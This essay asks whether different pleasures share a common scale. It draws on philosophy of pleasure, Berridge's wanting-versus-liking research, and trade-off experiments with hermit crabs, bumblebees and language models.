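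People easily rank pleasures. In Moen's example, the first four slices of bread are pleasant, the next two are neutral, and eating more after the seventh is painful. If pleasures had nothing in common, a weighted sum might still predict what people choose, but it could not be adding up amounts of pleasure.

Jeremy Bentham thought that each experience comes with a separate feeling of pleasure or pain, which varies only in amount. Moen compares this to a thermometer that responds to sunbeams, boiling water and ice cubes with a single temperature reading. But someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel pleasure in the mouth and pain in the finger at the same time. A single reading would show only the balance between them, and the person still feels both even if the brain subtracts the pain from the pleasure.

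In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2011) argues for a shared feeling that is much harder to notice. Every pleasant experience, he claims, contains many tiny instances of the same feeling, each too faint to pick out and scattered in different patterns. Sunbathing and drinking beer could then share this feeling even though Feldman can't find it. Bramble borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, in which someone stops noticing the whine of an old refrigerator and realises how unpleasant it was only when it stops. The example suggests that people can overlook an unpleasant experience, but not that all unpleasant experiences share one feeling. Bramble's theory also predicts that people will fail to find the shared feeling, so introspection can hardly count for or against it.

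Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to loudness. Rain and a symphony sound nothing alike, but one can be louder than the other, because loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary. Bramble objects that a tune disappears when its volume falls to zero, whereas a person who gets bored in a park is still sitting there. Temperature avoids this problem, because a bath that is neither warm nor cool is still a bath. Like pleasantness, temperature also extends in both directions from a neutral point.

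Roger Crisp compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue have no shade in common but are both colours, just as a hug and a meal feel different but both feel enjoyable. The comparison explains how different experiences can belong to one group, but not how to rank them, because red is not more of a colour than blue.

Other philosophers look for what pleasures have in common in the attitudes people take to them. Chris Heathwood holds that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it to be happening for its own sake. Feldman explains pleasure by the attitude of being pleased about something. Attitude theories allow for the variety of pleasures, since people can want very different things. They also provide a scale if wanting comes in degrees. But Moen points out that people seem to want pancakes because pancakes are pleasant. If being pleasant just means being wanted, that explanation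 is empty, and so is the claim that people choose whatever is most pleasant.

Bramble, Kagan and Heathwood all allow a single scale of pleasantness, although they disagree about what it measures. Rem Edwards, who thinks pleasures share only a loose family resemblance, gives no reason to expect one. Even on a single scale, pleasures would not necessarily add up. Two identical vacuum cleaners sound only a little louder than one, so sounds can be ranked by loudness even though their loudness doesn't simply add up. Similarly, a hug during a meal might be more pleasant than the hug or the meal alone, but less pleasant than the sum of the two.

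### Pleasantness as the common currency

*From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural‐Kind Approach to Pleasure* criticises this debate for relying on introspection. Researchers can instead ask what pleasantness does. In *Pleasure the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Cabanac argues that people and animals settle conflicts between motives by maximising pleasure. He told Salon that this holds for "any, and I mean any, decision in our lives" (*The point of pleasure*, 2004). His best evidence is that people's ratings of a game and of the cold predicted when they would leave a cooling room, which is a narrow basis for a claim about every decision.

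The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Valence and Value* (2018) that all pleasures, pains, emotions and moods have a valence, a positive or negative component, and that valence seems to help motivate every kind of intentional action. He describes how this works in *On Valence* (2023). Someone choosing between dinner with a friend and an evening finishing work imagines each in turn. Each image produces some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and the person generally chooses the option with the higher valence.

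Carruthers prefers to call valence a common scale rather than a common currency, because largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence. A person can compare the two without having a single quantity that runs from bad to good. This view fits the example of the chocolate and the pinched finger better than Bentham's thermometer does.

Valence may not have to be felt. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, counts signals of sugar and fat from the gut as unconscious pleasure. If such signals affect what people eat, valence can influence a choice without being felt. His account therefore supports a common scale of value in the brain more than a common scale of felt pleasure.

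The theory is also hard to refute, like a reward fitted to choices after the fact. Bramble imagines an ascetic who knows that a warm bath on a cold day would be very pleasant but considers such pleasures worthless and does not want one. Cabanac could say that the ascetic finds the thought of giving in more unpleasant than the bath would be pleasant, but he would have to measure that displeasure before the ascetic chose, as he did with the cold room.

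### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have separated how much animals want a reward from how much they like it. They measure wanting by what a rat will do to get the reward, and liking by the rat's facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do.

Berridge and Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats with almost no dopamine left in certain brain areas made no effort to eat and needed tube feeding to survive, but still licked their lips as much as other rats when sugar water reached their mouths. Rats can also want food more without liking it more. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, but the rats' faces showed no more liking for sugar than before, and sometimes more disgust. The rats that starved while pressing a bar for stimulation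 of the same region may therefore have wanted it far more than they enjoyed it.

If wanting and liking can differ, "one reward" could refer to either. Suppose Anna's wanting is 6 for crisps and 4 for a hug, while her liking is 3 for crisps and 5 for a hug. Crisps would have the higher reward in a model based on her choices, and the hug would have the higher reward in a model based on her enjoyment. Both models might be weighted sums, but with different weights. Cabanac's theory fails in this case because Anna chooses the less pleasant option.

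Carruthers can answer that someone who chooses crisps she does not enjoy is choosing by anticipated pleasure, which differs from the pleasure of eating. On his view, pleasure is part of how we represent whatever we desire, so the thought of crisps could be very pleasant even if the crisps are not. This would also explain why rats short of salt went straight to a lever that signalled salty water, although they had only ever disliked the water. But if anticipated pleasure can rise without any change in enjoyment, and the animal need not feel it, it is hard to see how it differs from what Berridge calls wanting.

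### What the kind of feeling adds

Cabanac (1979), in *Sensory pleasure*, distinguishes a sensation's quality, its intensity, and how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Something warm is pleasant to a person whose body is too cold and unpleasant to one whose body is too hot. Its pleasantness changes with what the body needs, even when it feels equally warm to the hand.

The quality and the pleasantness could therefore have different jobs. The quality tells a creature what it has or lacks, and so what to do next, while the amount of pleasure or displeasure settles how much this matters. For example, suppose Anna feels equally bad on two evenings, but for different reasons. A meal can remove up to 6 points of hunger, and a phone call can remove up to 6 points of loneliness:

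| | Hunger | Loneliness | Total displeasure | A meal removes | A call removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

If Anna knew only that her total displeasure was 10, she would be like Rolls's thirsty monkey with its unlabelled signal. She can choose between options using a single number for each, but she needs to know what is wrong to work out those numbers.

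The LessWrong formula has separate terms for hugs, food and finished tasks, so it already contains this information, and only the total leaves it out. The different feelings could therefore have a real function without being evidence against a weighted sum, since they would help to supply the terms that the brain adds.

The kind of feeling also matters for learning. In an example from Carruthers, someone eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting and can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks. The brain seems to search its memory of recent meals for the cause. Burning a hand on a stove might be just as unpleasant, but the sensible lesson is about the stove. If the brain recorded only how bad each event was, it would have nothing to guide where it looked for the cause.

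The amount of pleasure doesn't determine what to do next. Anna may enjoy a hug and the completion of her tax return equally, but she wants the hug to continue and has no wish to prolong the tax return or start another. Carruthers uses a case like this against the theory that enjoying something means wanting it to continue. The kind of feeling could help determine what to do, since satisfaction at completing a task can prompt a person to stop and turn to something else, whereas an equally strong pleasure in touch can prompt them to stay where they are.

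### Whether the label has to be felt

A label that nobody feels might do all of this as well as a feeling does. Dulberg and colleagues built simulated agents that could distinguish a shortage of water from a shortage of energy because the program stored the two levels separately. Nothing in the design required the agents to feel either shortage. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas similarly assumes that processes within the mind assign rewards to sensations without the person having to do it.

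The particular feeling also seems replaceable. Imagine that Anna's hunger had always felt the way loneliness feels to other people, and her loneliness the way hunger feels to them. If she still ate when short of food and called friends when short of company, her behaviour would be the same. She needs two states that she can tell apart and that lead to the right actions. But this assumes that feelings can be swapped without changing anything else, which may be impossible if directing attention to food is part of how hunger feels.

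Pilots who run short of oxygen at high altitude often feel fine, because the urge to breathe depends mainly on carbon dioxide. Sensors in their arteries detect the shortage and make them breathe faster, but this may not prompt them to put on a mask. An unfelt signal can therefore trigger a reflex without affecting a decision, although lack of oxygen also clouds judgement.

A warning light on the instrument panel can solve the problem without making the pilot feel breathless. The information can therefore affect the decision without the usual feeling. But the pilot still has to notice the light, so the example doesn't show whether information must become conscious in some form before a person can use it flexibly.

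Human feelings could affect behaviour even if an unfelt label could have the same effects. A steel bridge could carry the traffic that crosses a wooden one, but the wood still holds up the wooden bridge. Similarly, human hunger may be a felt state that also functions as a label. Even then, a sum might encode everything that the feeling does, in which case the feeling would do nothing that a number cannot.

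### Crabs, bees and trade-offs

Some biologists take trade-offs between harm and benefit as evidence that an animal feels pain. A reflex produces much the same response whatever else is at stake. People can weigh pain against other goods, so an animal that makes similar trade-offs may feel pain too.

Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel tested this in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009). Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. Elwood and Appel gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left when the shell was of a species they preferred. Most of the shocked crabs stayed, but when later offered a new shell, they approached it faster, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in than unshocked crabs.

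The two kinds of shell might have differed in how much of the shock reached the crab. In 2016, Barry Magee and Elwood instead varied the smell of the water. Crabs were less likely to abandon their shells when they could smell a predator, although a strong smell of a harmless animal also kept them inside. Their response therefore depended on more than the shock itself, but may not have depended on danger in particular.

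In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons and colleagues (2022) let bees choose between feeders heated to 55°C and unheated ones. The heated feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution, while the unheated ones held between 10 and 40 per cent. When both were equally sweet, the bees avoided the heat. As the unheated solution weakened, the bees fed more often from the hot feeders. The bees told the feeders apart by colours they had learned, so the trade-off must have involved the brain and not only the nerves that detect heat.

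These experiments show that small animals can let different goods and harms affect one decision. They are much weaker evidence of feeling, because a calculation simple enough for a pocket calculator can produce the same pattern. Suppose a bee gives each feeder one point for every 10 per cent of sugar and subtracts 2.5 points for heat. A hot feeder with 40 per cent sugar scores 4 - 2.5 = 1.5. The bee will prefer an unheated feeder with 20 per cent sugar, which scores 2, but not one with 10 per cent, which scores 1. If its choices are partly random, it will visit the hot feeder more often as the sugar in the unheated one decreases.

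In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked language models to score as many points as possible in a game. In some versions, the prompt said that the option with the most points would also cause pain of a certain intensity. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly stopped choosing that option once the described pain was strong enough. The prompt only described the pain, and the models had learned from text in which people avoid severe pain. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested how costs and rewards changed models' choices in a virtual environment, but they were unsure whether their methods measured the models' welfare.

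Crabs and bees can't have copied their trade-offs from human writing, but they could still be making them by a simple calculation. Researchers could find out how strongly a trade-off suggests feeling by testing people, who can report what they feel. They could add a mildly unpleasant stimulus, too faint to notice, to one of two options and see whether people demand a larger reward for choosing it. If they do, people can weigh a harm without being aware of it, and the same behaviour in a crab would be weak evidence of pain. If people make the trade only when they notice the stimulus, the crab's behaviour would be stronger evidence, though a crab might still be able to make the trade without feeling anything.
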